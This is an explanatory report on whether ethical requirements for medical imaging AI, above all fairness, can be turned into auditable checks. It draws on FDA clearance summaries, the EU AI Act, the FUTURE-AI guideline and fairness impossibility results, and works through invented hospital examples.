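# Can ethical requirements for medical imaging AI be turned into auditable technical checks?

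## What does it take to turn an ethical requirement into a check?

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and similar images and gives a result to a clinician. Developers typically train a model on many thousands of past images labelled with the diagnosis, and it learns which patterns go with which disease. Imaging is by far the largest branch of medical AI. According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), imaging tools made up 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI products listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the United States.

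Ethical requirements are the moral or legal demands that guidelines and laws place on these tools, such as being fair to all patient groups, protecting privacy, being transparent and leaving a human in charge. They rarely come with a number. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* (Jha, Durak and colleagues, 2025) calls for data collection rigorous enough that algorithms "exhibit minimal bias". To hold a vendor to that, a hospital would have to decide what to measure, which patients to compare, and how much bias counts as minimal. *Ethics by Design* (Khan and Khan, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty of ensuring fairness in imaging AI to the lack of a standard benchmark. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that developers and hospitals had put ethical principles into practice only to a limited extent.

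### From an image to a flag

US regulators sort imaging AI by what it does, under rules published in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Measurement software outlines an organ or finds landmarks on it. Detection software points to a suspicious spot. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent product that locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. Diagnostic software also characterises the spot, for instance as suspicious for cancer. Triage software alerts clinicians that an urgent case is waiting, without marking the image, and under the US rules it may not remove any case from the queue.

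Software that drafts the radiologist's report is newer. Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc was developing a feature to write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. A competitor, Harrison.ai, stated in a late November press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft* (2026), that its drafting tool is for investigational use only and has no FDA clearance.

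Triage is the easiest of these to test because the output is a yes or a no. The model gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the tool flags every image that scores above a fixed value, called the operating point. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff, lists an operating point of 0.3849 for flagging vertebral compression fractures. Someone has to choose this value, because a lower one catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

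Judging whether a flag was right requires a reference standard, the best available answer for each case, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. The tool's accuracy can then be calculated by counting its right and wrong answers. For example, a triage tool from the Indian company Qure.ai, which the FDA cleared in August 2023, looks for collapsed lungs and for fluid around the lungs. For the collapsed-lung test, three chest radiologists with at least ten years' experience determined the correct answer for 613 X-rays. They found a collapsed lung in 201, and the tool flagged 190 of those, so its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) was 94.5%. Of the 412 X-rays without a collapsed lung, it left 397 unflagged, a specificity of 96.4%.

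Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease. In Qure.ai's test it was 190 out of 205, or 93%, but that figure does not apply to a hospital, because a third of the test images showed a collapsed lung. If only one X-ray in a hundred showed one, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 95 correct flags and 360 false ones in 10,000 images, a positive predictive value of 21%.

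Two further measures, the area under the curve (AUC) and calibration, assess the scores themselves. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Qure.ai's tool reached 0.989. Calibration is how well the scores match the actual frequency of disease. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the images it scores at 0.3 are diseased. A tool can rank images well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated tool would leave its AUC unchanged but make it understate the risk of disease.

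### When a check can take place

The cheapest test is to run the software on stored images. This is usually the main test for triage tools, for which RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* lists sensitivity, specificity, AUC and time to notification as the usual measures. It measures the software's output but not what a clinician then does with it.

A reader study closes some of that gap. Clinicians read the same images with and without the tool, and for detection and diagnosis tools, US rules require evidence that readers do better with it. Harrison.ai reports that in a pilot reader study of its drafting tool, seeing a draft cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal validation, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That second figure describes only the drafts. Only a reader study or real use could show whether a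 hurried radiologist would have kept those findings in the final report.

Both kinds of test can run entirely on old images. A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. The RSNA, a radiologists' society, said in February 2026 that such trials of AI devices remain relatively scarce and that developers train most imaging models on past data alone. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a Delphi study (a method that polls experts over several rounds), the panel wanted trials to fix outcomes and reference standards in advance and to assess performance across different populations.

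In 2025, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In April 2026, the agency refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several kinds of imaging AI from this review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA cited its own records for one type of device. Over several years, it had put every application that it later cleared on hold first, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the test methods or results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. This is decent evidence that companies' own testing needs outside review, though a hold is a request for more information, and the FDA eventually cleared all of these products.

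Clearance does not show how well a tool will work in a particular hospital. Scanners differ in resolution and contrast, and Jha and colleagues note that a model's performance drops on images unlike those it was trained on. Hospitals therefore have reason to run a local acceptance test, in which they try the tool on their own images before using it. Post-deployment monitoring repeats the measurement once the tool is in use, but the reference standard can then be hard to obtain. According to Carey, the FDA observed that doctors often cannot tell whether a flagged screening mammogram is a false alarm without a biopsy. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons for keeping review before sale.

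### The parts of an auditable check

An auditable check is one that a third party can repeat and a product can fail. It needs a claim, a measure, a data set, a pass mark and a consequence. Published guidelines (such as FUTURE-AI, an international consensus on medical AI) and device laws differ in how many of these they supply.

A file that the FDA released in February 2025 comes close to having all five. It covers a chest X-ray triage tool from the Taiwanese company Ever Fortune.AI. The claim is that the tool detects breathing tubes whose tip is at the wrong height in the windpipe. The measures are sensitivity and specificity against the majority view of three radiologists. The data are 940 consecutive X-rays from several US sites, one per patient, none of which the company had used in development. The company set a goal of 80% for both measures beforehand. The tool's sensitivity was 89.0%,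 with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that the data leave plausible) from 84.6% to 92.3%, and its specificity was 93.5%. The consequence is that a product without clearance cannot go on sale. The file lacks full repeatability, because outsiders can recalculate the results from the counts in the public summary but cannot rerun the test without the images.

Even in this simple case, someone has made a choice at every step, including what counts as "wrong". Ever Fortune.AI's tool treats a tube as misplaced if the tip is more than 7 cm or less than 3 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe forks. BriefCase, the older product it was compared with, uses 5 cm and 2 cm. A tube 6 cm above the carina is therefore misplaced by BriefCase's definition but not by Ever Fortune.AI's, and the FDA found the two products substantially equivalent. There may be good clinical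 reasons for either definition, but a sensitivity of 89% means little without knowing which one the radiologists applied.

The pass mark is also open. The US rules call for "pass/fail criteria" in a product's software documentation but set no figure, and cleared products have had to meet different ones. Qure.ai's tool had to exceed an AUC of 0.95. For another Ever Fortune.AI product, the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, according to a copy of the FDA summary at the consultancy Innolitics. An AUC takes no account of the operating point, so a tool could exceed 0.95 and still miss a good deal of disease at the operating point used in practice. A requirement on the lower end of the interval is harder to meet with a small test set, which is presumably the intention.

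Someone also has to decide which patients the pass mark covers. The US rules require enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each, but they don't set a minimum level of performance for any of them. Qure.ai reported an AUC for collapsed lung of 0.987 in men, 0.993 in women, and 0.925 in the 37 scans with no recorded sex. The last figure is below the pass mark of 0.95, but the pass mark applied only to the test set as a whole. With 37 scans and an interval from 0.85 to 1, that figure is weak evidence of a real problem, but the tool would have failed if every subgroup had been required to reach 0.95. Ever Fortune.AI states in its summary that its tube-checking tool did well across sex, age, ethnicity and X-ray manufacturer, but gives no subgroup figures.

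Settling how the tool will be used first can make these choices less arbitrary. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, which deals with a drone for sorting battlefield casualties, points to a usability engineering method that sets out who will use the system, where, under what time pressure and what happens if it fails, before turning the principles into measures. The project's own ethics checklist did not reach that last step. It requires that recommendations be "explainable to the users" but gives no way to tell whether they are. The same order makes sense for imaging. A sensitivity of 80% may be tolerable in a tool that only moves urgent cases up a queue that radiologists will read to the end anyway, but it would be alarming if nobody looked at the cases the tool didn't flag.

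Many requirements that look like checks can be met by producing a document. *The future of multimorbidity management in the older adults*, on AI for patients with several chronic diseases, recommends both a performance requirement and a documentation requirement. A model would be approved only if its performance differed between patient groups by less than some safety limit, for example 5%. Every model would also need a model card, a short standard statement of its purpose and limits. A bad tool can fail the performance requirement, although someone still has to specify which measure the 5% applies to. The same tool would meet the model card requirement if its card was complete, even if the card reported a sensitivity of 60% in women. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* compares reporting standards such as SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports. These also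 cover what researchers should write down, so a trial with poor results complies if it reports them fully. Such documents are still worth having, since nobody can repeat a test without a description of the data and the method.

### Three ways to test whether a tool is fair

An invented example makes the choices easier to see. A hospital has a chest X-ray triage tool and tests it on 10,000 stored images, for which a panel of radiologists has supplied the reference standard. Group A accounts for 8,000 of the images, and 10% of them show the disease. Group B accounts for 2,000, and 5% show it. That makes 800 diseased images in group A and 100 in group B. The requirement is that "the tool must be fair", and the hospital will not switch the tool on if it fails. Here are three candidate checks:

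1. Sensitivity in the two groups differs by no more than 5 percentage points.
2. Positive predictive value in the two groups differs by no more than 5 percentage points.
3. In each group separately, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80%.

All three checks are repeatable, and a product could fail any of them. They rest on different ideas of fairness. Equal sensitivity means that a sick patient in group B is about as likely to move up the queue as one in group A, though a tool that missed half of all disease in both groups would pass this check. Equal positive predictive value means that a flag is equally reliable whichever group the patient is in. A minimum for each group allows a gap between groups as long as the tool works well enough in each.

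The same tool can pass one check and fail another. Suppose it finds 85% of the disease in both groups. It passes the first check because the gap in sensitivity is zero. On the third check, the minimum sensitivity, group A passes with an interval that starts at about 82%, while group B fails with one that starts at about 77%. The intervals differ only because group B has 100 diseased images and group A has 800. If the tool instead finds 97% in group A and 90% in group B, it fails the equal-sensitivity check by two points but passes the minimum in both groups, since group B's interval now starts at about 83%. On the second check, a tool with equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups would have a lower positive predictive value in group B, because the disease is half as common there.

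People can draw one of three conclusions from an example like this. The most optimistic is that most ethical requirements can be converted into checks, but that this still needs agreement and effort. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects repeated calls for agreed metrics. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) considers the objection that organisations may not yet be able to measure what a certificate would need, but still argues for independent certification. A more cautious view is that some requirements can be converted only in part. A hospital can count missed disease by group, for example, but can test only some of what it means for a clinician to be in charge. The third position is that conversion replaces the requirement with a different one. Once "fair" has become "a gap of no more than five points", a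 tool can pass the check even though it is still unclear whether it treats patients justly.

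## Do existing guidelines and laws say anything that can be tested?

Existing guidelines and laws often name something to measure, but they nearly always let the company that makes the tool decide what result counts as a pass. Some of the laws carry heavy penalties.

### What FUTURE-AI asks of developers

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), produced by 117 experts from 50 countries, is one of the most detailed guidelines. Its 30 recommendations fall under six principles and a general category for matters such as privacy and regulation. The principles are fairness, universality (the tool works beyond the hospital that helped to build it), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The final text covers all healthcare AI, but the working groups that wrote the first drafts used medical imaging as their common example.

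Some of the recommendations name a measure, some call for a procedure, and some only state an aim. The table sorts eight of them. A few could arguably go in a different category, because the measures often appear in a separate list of examples rather than in the recommendation itself.

| Recommendation | What developers should do | Type | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate fairness | Compare subgroups on measures such as sensitivity or statistical parity | Measure | The choice of measure and the largest gap allowed |
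| Evaluate explanations | Score them for correctness, then try them out on users | Measure | A minimum score |
| Evaluate user experience | Use a standard usability questionnaire and time the users | Measure | A minimum score |
| Test on external data | Use data sets separate from the training data, usually from several sites | Procedure | A minimum result on those data |
| Audit periodically | Fix dates, data sets and criteria for repeat tests | Procedure | The result that would force an update |
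| Keep a log | Record the tool's predictions and the clinicians' decisions | Procedure | Access to the log |
| Train on representative data | Match the training data to real-world practice | Aim | A definition of "representative" |
| Consider social and environmental issues | Think about jobs, skills and carbon emissions | Aim | Almost everything |

The procedures are easier to test than they look. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer keeps a log. Another suggested step is to confirm, yes or no, that no evaluation data went into training. The obvious pass mark is zero shared patients, which an auditor with access to both data sets could check by comparing patient identifiers.

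None of the 30 recommendations sets a pass mark for a tool's performance, though the guidance on fairness comes closest. An earlier version of *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) asked developers to minimise biases as far as possible or to identify and report them. The 2025 version says that perfect fairness may be impossible, but that a fair tool should show "at least highly similar performance across subgroups". This is closer to a test because an auditor would know what to compare, but not whether a sensitivity of 97% in one group and 90% in another counts as highly similar.

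The only figure for fairness is in the list of examples, where a tool counts as fair if its "statistical parity difference" lies between −0.1 and 0.1. This is the difference between the shares of two groups that the tool flags, regardless of who has the disease. In the invented hospital from the previous section, 10% of group A's X-rays and 5% of group B's showed disease. Suppose a tool finds 85% of the disease in group A and none of it in group B, and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy images in both. It then flags 13% of group A and just under 5% of group B. The difference is about 0.08, so the tool passes even though it misses every sick patient in group B. A perfect tool would fail if 25% of one group had the disease and 10% of the other. Lekadir and colleagues offer the range only as an illustration, but a hospital that copied it into a contract would not be testing whether the tool detects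 disease equally well in both groups.

The experts left out specifics on purpose. They put 55 draft recommendations to a survey and dropped those that drew heavy criticism, mostly for prescribing particular methods. They later dropped a proposal that third parties carry out the clinical evaluations, which they judged impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. In the final vote, disagreement was below 5% on every recommendation. Getting 117 people to agree that developers should evaluate bias is much easier than getting them to agree on a specific limit, such as a maximum gap of five points.

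Two older and broader documents specify less. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance has six principles, all of them aims, such as protecting autonomy and ensuring inclusiveness and equity. As Lekadir and colleagues point out, WHO wrote it for health ministries and government agencies and left out technical and clinical detail. ALTAI, a self-assessment list that an EU expert group published in 2020, consists of questions for developers of any kind of AI. One is whether the developer has used quantitative analysis to test its chosen definition of fairness. A developer can truthfully answer yes even if the system failed that test, and nobody else has to see the answer.

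### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns many of the same aims into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device is high-risk if the EU's device regulation requires it to be examined before sale by a notified body, an organisation designated to assess devices. That covers most software that helps doctors diagnose disease. The Act clearly supplies one of the five parts of an auditable check, the consequence, because a company that breaches the duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

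The Act's data requirements are mainly procedural. Training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Companies must look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take "appropriate" measures against them. An auditor could check whether a company had looked for these biases. But if the company found a sensitivity of 92% in men and 86% in women and did nothing, the Act gives no numerical threshold for judging whether that was acceptable.

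A tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company chooses the figure, but the instructions for use must state it and how the company measured it. The transparency duty also requires this, and it requires the instructions to give the tool's performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. Anyone who reads the instructions can check whether the figures are there, and a hospital can compare them with results on its own images.

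Human oversight is harder to test. The design must allow the people in charge to understand the tool's limits, override its output and stop it. An inspector can easily check whether a radiologist can dismiss a flag. The design must also help users stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the tool, but the Act names no measure for this. After sale, companies must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the tool is in use, but the Act does not specify how large a drop in performance requires action.

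The article on risk management contains the provision closest to a complete check. Companies must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" (pass marks) that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A company that set its sensitivity target at 85% cannot lower it to 80% after seeing a result of 82%. But it could have chosen 80% at the start, unless the notified body objected that this was too low for the tool's purpose.

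None of this binds device makers yet. Under the 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Devices stay under both the AI Act and the device regulation, although the European Commission may limit requirements where the two overlap. Key technical standards are also unfinished. Authorities presume that a company complies with a duty if it follows the officially recognised standard for it, so specific measures and test methods are likely to appear in these standards. But a standard written for all high-risk AI, from recruitment software to chest X-ray tools, is very unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for detecting collapsed lungs.

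The device regulation is already in force and takes much the same approach. A company must plan its clinical evaluation in advance and specify how it will judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the current state of medicine. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of this regulation that would, among other changes, move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties apply only through later rules for each sector. The Omnibus kept devices where they were. The revision becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

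### US rules and drafts

The FDA gives more detail than the EU about how to run a test. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI device and includes an example model card. The agency recommends that companies plan to analyse subgroups by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the make of scanner. It also recommends that they set their criteria for success before the study and justify them on clinical grounds. The draft suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

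Auditors could use some of the advice to catch tools that pass unfairly. For example, a tool may reject poor-quality images before analysing them, and if the rejected images include the difficult cases, its accuracy will look better than it is. The FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the tool had got every rejected image wrong. Suppose a test set has 100 diseased images, and a tool rejects 10 of them and finds the disease in 76 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 84% on the images it accepted and 76% on the FDA's worst-case assumption. If the pass mark were 80%, the tool would pass on the first figure and fail on the second.

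The draft's requirements for subgroups are much weaker. Companies need enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about it. Otherwise they should try to include "reasonable numbers". If a test set has 20 diseased images from one ethnic group and the tool finds 17, its sensitivity there is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%. To raise the lower end above 80% at the same sensitivity, the company would need about 250 diseased images from that group. If 5% of X-rays show the disease, it would have to collect about 5,000 X-rays. The expense is a fair reason not to demand this for every subgroup. But without that requirement, a company can report on all the recommended subgroups without showing that its tool works in any of the small ones.

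The draft doesn't set a maximum performance gap between subgroups either, but it does give reviewers grounds to object to one. Poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients, which may limit the uses the company can sell it for. The FDA also warns that if a device poses a significant risk to some patients, disclosing that risk may not be enough to control it.

All of this is advice, since "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation and companies may use other methods that satisfy the law. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the final version among the guidance that the agency will publish if resources permit (the B-list).

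In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, a category that would include tools that draft radiology reports. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a detailed account, though the firm sells regulatory services to companies that make such devices. The discussion paper proposes ten things to test, including whether a device recognises emergencies, reports its uncertainty and answers rephrased questions consistently, and how well it performs across subgroups. Companies would again set their acceptance criteria in advance.

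The paper's most useful idea for pass marks is a way to judge outputs that have no single right answer. Two radiologists may describe the same X-ray differently and both be right, so nobody can simply mark a draft report correct or incorrect. The FDA suggests judging such outputs against the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or against "a median clinician in practice". The second would be a relative pass mark, requiring the tool to do at least as well as a typical doctor.

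The web page for the FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, warns that the paper does not communicate the agency's expectations about evidence. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, and objects that the paper does not discuss how companies should write those requirements for a generative device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sorts devices by risk without specifying how much scrutiny each level would bring. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments, with competing advice, by the time RAPS published *GenAI*. For now, the paper suggests more things to measure but sets no requirement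 that a product could fail.

A separate US rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's extension to gender identity, but left the protections for race, age and disability in place.

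The rule sets no measure or pass mark, and its more specific duties are hard to apply to imaging. A kidney function formula that adjusts for race uses race as an input, but a chest X-ray model usually receives only the image, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to identify. The general ban on discrimination would still apply if the model missed more disease in Black patients, but the hospital would have to work out for itself how to check for this.

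The UK is at an earlier stage. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission to advise it on rules for AI in healthcare. Products do not have to meet the commission's September 2026 recommendations unless the regulator or Parliament turns them into rules.

### Can a product fail a duty that has no pass mark?

The main argument for leaving pass marks open is that uses differ too much. Lekadir and colleagues reject a "one-size-fits-all approach" for this reason, and add that for some recommendations no standard exists yet. Two tools that both have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% show why the use matters. The first reads screening mammograms and, if 1 in 200 shows cancer, raises about 22 false alarms for every cancer it finds. The second looks for bleeding in emergency head scans and, if 1 in 5 shows a bleed, raises fewer than one false alarm for every two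 bleeds it finds. Doctors might welcome the second tool and switch off the first, and no single pass mark for sensitivity and specificity would be right for both.

A reviewer with the power to refuse a product can enforce a duty that has no numerical pass mark. Sonja Fulmer, deputy director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said that the agency had denied products because their performance data did not represent patients adequately, according to MedTech Dive. No rule defines "adequately" with a number. The FDA has also repeatedly put imaging applications with weak test methods on hold.

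The objection is right that nobody else can repeat the reviewer's judgement. The FDA's public database lists only the devices it has cleared, so outsiders cannot compare a product that failed for poor representation with one that narrowly passed. A company also cannot know in advance how many patients from a given group would be enough. For these reasons, a duty of this kind isn't an auditable check, even though a product can fail it.

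The different uses of imaging AI rule out one pass mark for all of it, but they don't prevent regulators from setting one for each type of device. The FDA already sets numerical pass marks for a class of continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear on the skin. At low glucose levels, for instance, the lower confidence bound for the share of readings within 15 mg/dL of a blood test must exceed 85%. US rules already sort imaging AI by type, so the agency could in principle set a pass mark for, say, software that flags collapsed lungs.

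Glucose is an easier case, however, because a blood test gives a reference standard that everyone accepts. For breathing tubes, two cleared products define "misplaced" differently. A regulator would have to settle the definition before a sensitivity figure meant anything, and then repeat this for dozens of other findings. It would also have to update the pass marks, since one that was demanding in 2026 could be trivial to meet a few years later.

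A relative pass mark, such as the FDA's median clinician, avoids some of this work because it adjusts to the task and rises as practice improves. But it also carries over clinicians' faults. If doctors miss more disease in one group of patients, a tool that misses just as much in that group would pass. Someone concerned about fairness would also want a minimum for each group.

A more modest option is to let companies keep choosing their own pass marks but require them to publish these before testing, along with the subgroups they apply to and the reasons for choosing them. The AI Act and the FDA's draft already call for criteria set in advance, so the main new requirement would be to publish them. Hospitals could then compare the targets of competing products, and a company that aimed for 80% when its rivals aimed for 90% would have to explain why.

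## Can fairness be written as a test with a pass mark?

Yes, but someone first has to choose a definition of fairness. Mathematically, a tool can't meet all the reasonable definitions at once unless the disease is equally common in every group or the tool makes almost no mistakes.

### Five definitions of a fair tool

A test counts four outcomes for each group's images: diseased images that the tool flags (true positives, TP) or misses (false negatives, FN), and healthy images that it flags (false positives, FP) or does not flag (true negatives, TN). The false positive rate is the share of healthy images that the tool flags, which equals one minus specificity.

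| Definition | Formula | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) is the same in every group | The tool misses more of the disease in one group |
| Equal false positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) is the same in every group | Healthy people in one group get more false alarms |
| Equal positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) is the same in every group | A flag is less reliable in one group |
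| Calibration within groups | Of the images with score s, a share s shows disease, in every group | The same score means a different risk |
| Best worst-group performance | Of the available models, choose the one with the highest min(M_A, M_B), where M is a measure such as sensitivity | The worst-served group is worse off than it needs to be |

Patients might not be checked again until their next screening appointment, so unequal sensitivity means that more cancers grow unnoticed in one group than in another. Unequal false positive rates mean that healthy people in one group have more recalls and biopsies. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that unnecessary tests are alarming at best and can kill if they are intrusive enough.

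In triage, a radiologist eventually reads every image, so a patient the AI misses waits longer but still gets a diagnosis. A false alarm does very little harm to the flagged patient, but it delays sick patients further down the queue. Those patients may belong to either group, so an unequal false positive rate is weaker evidence of unfairness in triage than in screening.

In diagnosis, doctors see the score before they know whether the patient has the disease, so positive predictive value and calibration matter more. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk in men and a 15% risk in women, a doctor who treats equal scores equally will send too many women for biopsy.

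Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive value across groups. Suppose a tool flags every image that scores above 0.3, and most flagged images score about 0.9 in one group and about 0.4 in the other. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, about 90% of flags will be correct in the first group and about 40% in the second.

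The criterion of best worst-group performance comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, suggests that this criterion may suit diagnosis better than equality between groups, because it fits the medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm. On its own, the criterion only ranks models, so a product can't fail it unless someone adds a minimum score or names a rival model to beat.

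### Why a tool can't meet them all

The best-known proofs of the conflict came from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, and that the software could not have had equal error rates as well as equally reliable ratings, because the groups reoffended at different rates.

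The proof needs only the four counts. In a group of N patients with disease prevalence p, the tool makes p × N × sensitivity correct flags and (1 − p) × N × FPR false ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of false to correct flags is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

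If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ.

In the invented hospital from the first section, 10% of group A's 8,000 X-rays and 5% of group B's 2,000 show disease. Suppose the triage tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. In group A, it correctly flags 720 X-rays and wrongly flags another 720, so its PPV is 50%. In group B, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 190, so its PPV is about 32%.

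For group B's PPV to reach 50% at the same sensitivity, the tool could wrongly flag only 90 of the 1,900 healthy X-rays. Group B's false positive rate would then be about 4.7%, less than half of group A's 10%. The identity gives the same rate (0.05/0.95 × 1 × 0.9).

The hospital can't get there just by raising the operating point for group B, because that also lowers sensitivity. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, group B's PPV reaches 50% only when its sensitivity drops to about 80%. The tool would then miss 20 of the group's 100 sick patients instead of 10.

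Allowing a small gap doesn't help much either. If sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity is the same in both groups, the gap in PPV narrows to five points only when specificity rises to about 99.5% or falls to 10%. The gap is small at 10% because the tool flags nearly everyone, which makes a positive result almost equally uninformative in both groups.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about the scores themselves, which holds at any operating point. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for diseased people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if prevalence is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect.

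The invented hospital shows why. In both groups, diseased patients have an average score of x and healthy patients an average score of y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its prevalence, so 0.10 = 0.10x + 0.90y in group A and 0.05 = 0.05x + 0.95y in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every diseased patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence.

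A tool that produces flags rather than scores can also avoid the conflict if it raises no false alarms. Its PPV is then 100% in every group, and its sensitivity can be equal across groups without being perfect. A test designer can remove the conflict from the test results by choosing images so that prevalence is the same in both groups, but it would return once the tool was used on real patients.

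The results still allow some combinations, such as equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups, whatever the prevalence of disease in each. That pair is a sensible choice for a triage tool, since radiologists check every flag anyway, but flags will be less reliable in the group where disease is rarer.

### Four ways to set the pass mark

After choosing a definition of fairness, we still have to decide what result is good enough. The simplest answer is a floor, a minimum that every group must reach. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) writes this as M(A = a) > t for every group a, where M can be any measure and t is the minimum.

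The floor also needs a rule about who has to prove what, which matters most for small subgroups. One test in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) starts by assuming that every subgroup above a certain size reaches the floor, and the auditor looks for evidence that one does not. In the US, device makers often have to show instead that the lower end of a confidence interval is above the pass mark. In the first section, a tool that found 85 of group B's 100 diseased images failed an 80% floor because its interval started at about 77%. The same tool would pass if the auditor had to prove that it fell short.

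Another option is to limit the gap between groups. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) did this in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* for their company's software, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. They allowed error rates to differ by up to five percentage points and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference. A comparison passed if the whole interval lay within five points of zero, failed if the whole interval lay outside that range, and was otherwise inconclusive. On 7,166 cases, most comparisons passed, but the one by race and ethnicity was inconclusive because the subgroups were too small.

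This is much better than the common practice of treating "no significant difference" as a pass. A small study will rarely find a significant difference even when a large one exists, so a company could pass by testing fewer patients. Under the rule that Selvaraj and colleagues used, a small study leads to no verdict. Even a tool with a sensitivity of exactly 85% in both groups of the invented hospital would get no verdict, because the interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 points. The weak part of the rule is the five-point margin. The paper describes it as the smallest difference that matters in this kind of work but doesn't show how the company arrived at it.

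A non-inferiority margin is one-sided. The tool may do better in group B than in group A, but not worse by more than the margin. The test can also compare the tool with current practice, requiring it to find nearly as much disease in group B as radiologists do without it. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) call for studies to test whether AUC is equivalent across groups, using a margin fixed in advance.

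*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) shows how researchers can justify a margin, although it compares models rather than groups of patients. The margin was 0.005 in AUC, fixed before the analysis for three reasons: no smaller difference would plausibly matter, it was about a tenth of the effect under study, and it was about as large as the random variation between training runs. Only the first would carry over to a fairness test, since patients have no reason to care how much a model varies between training runs.

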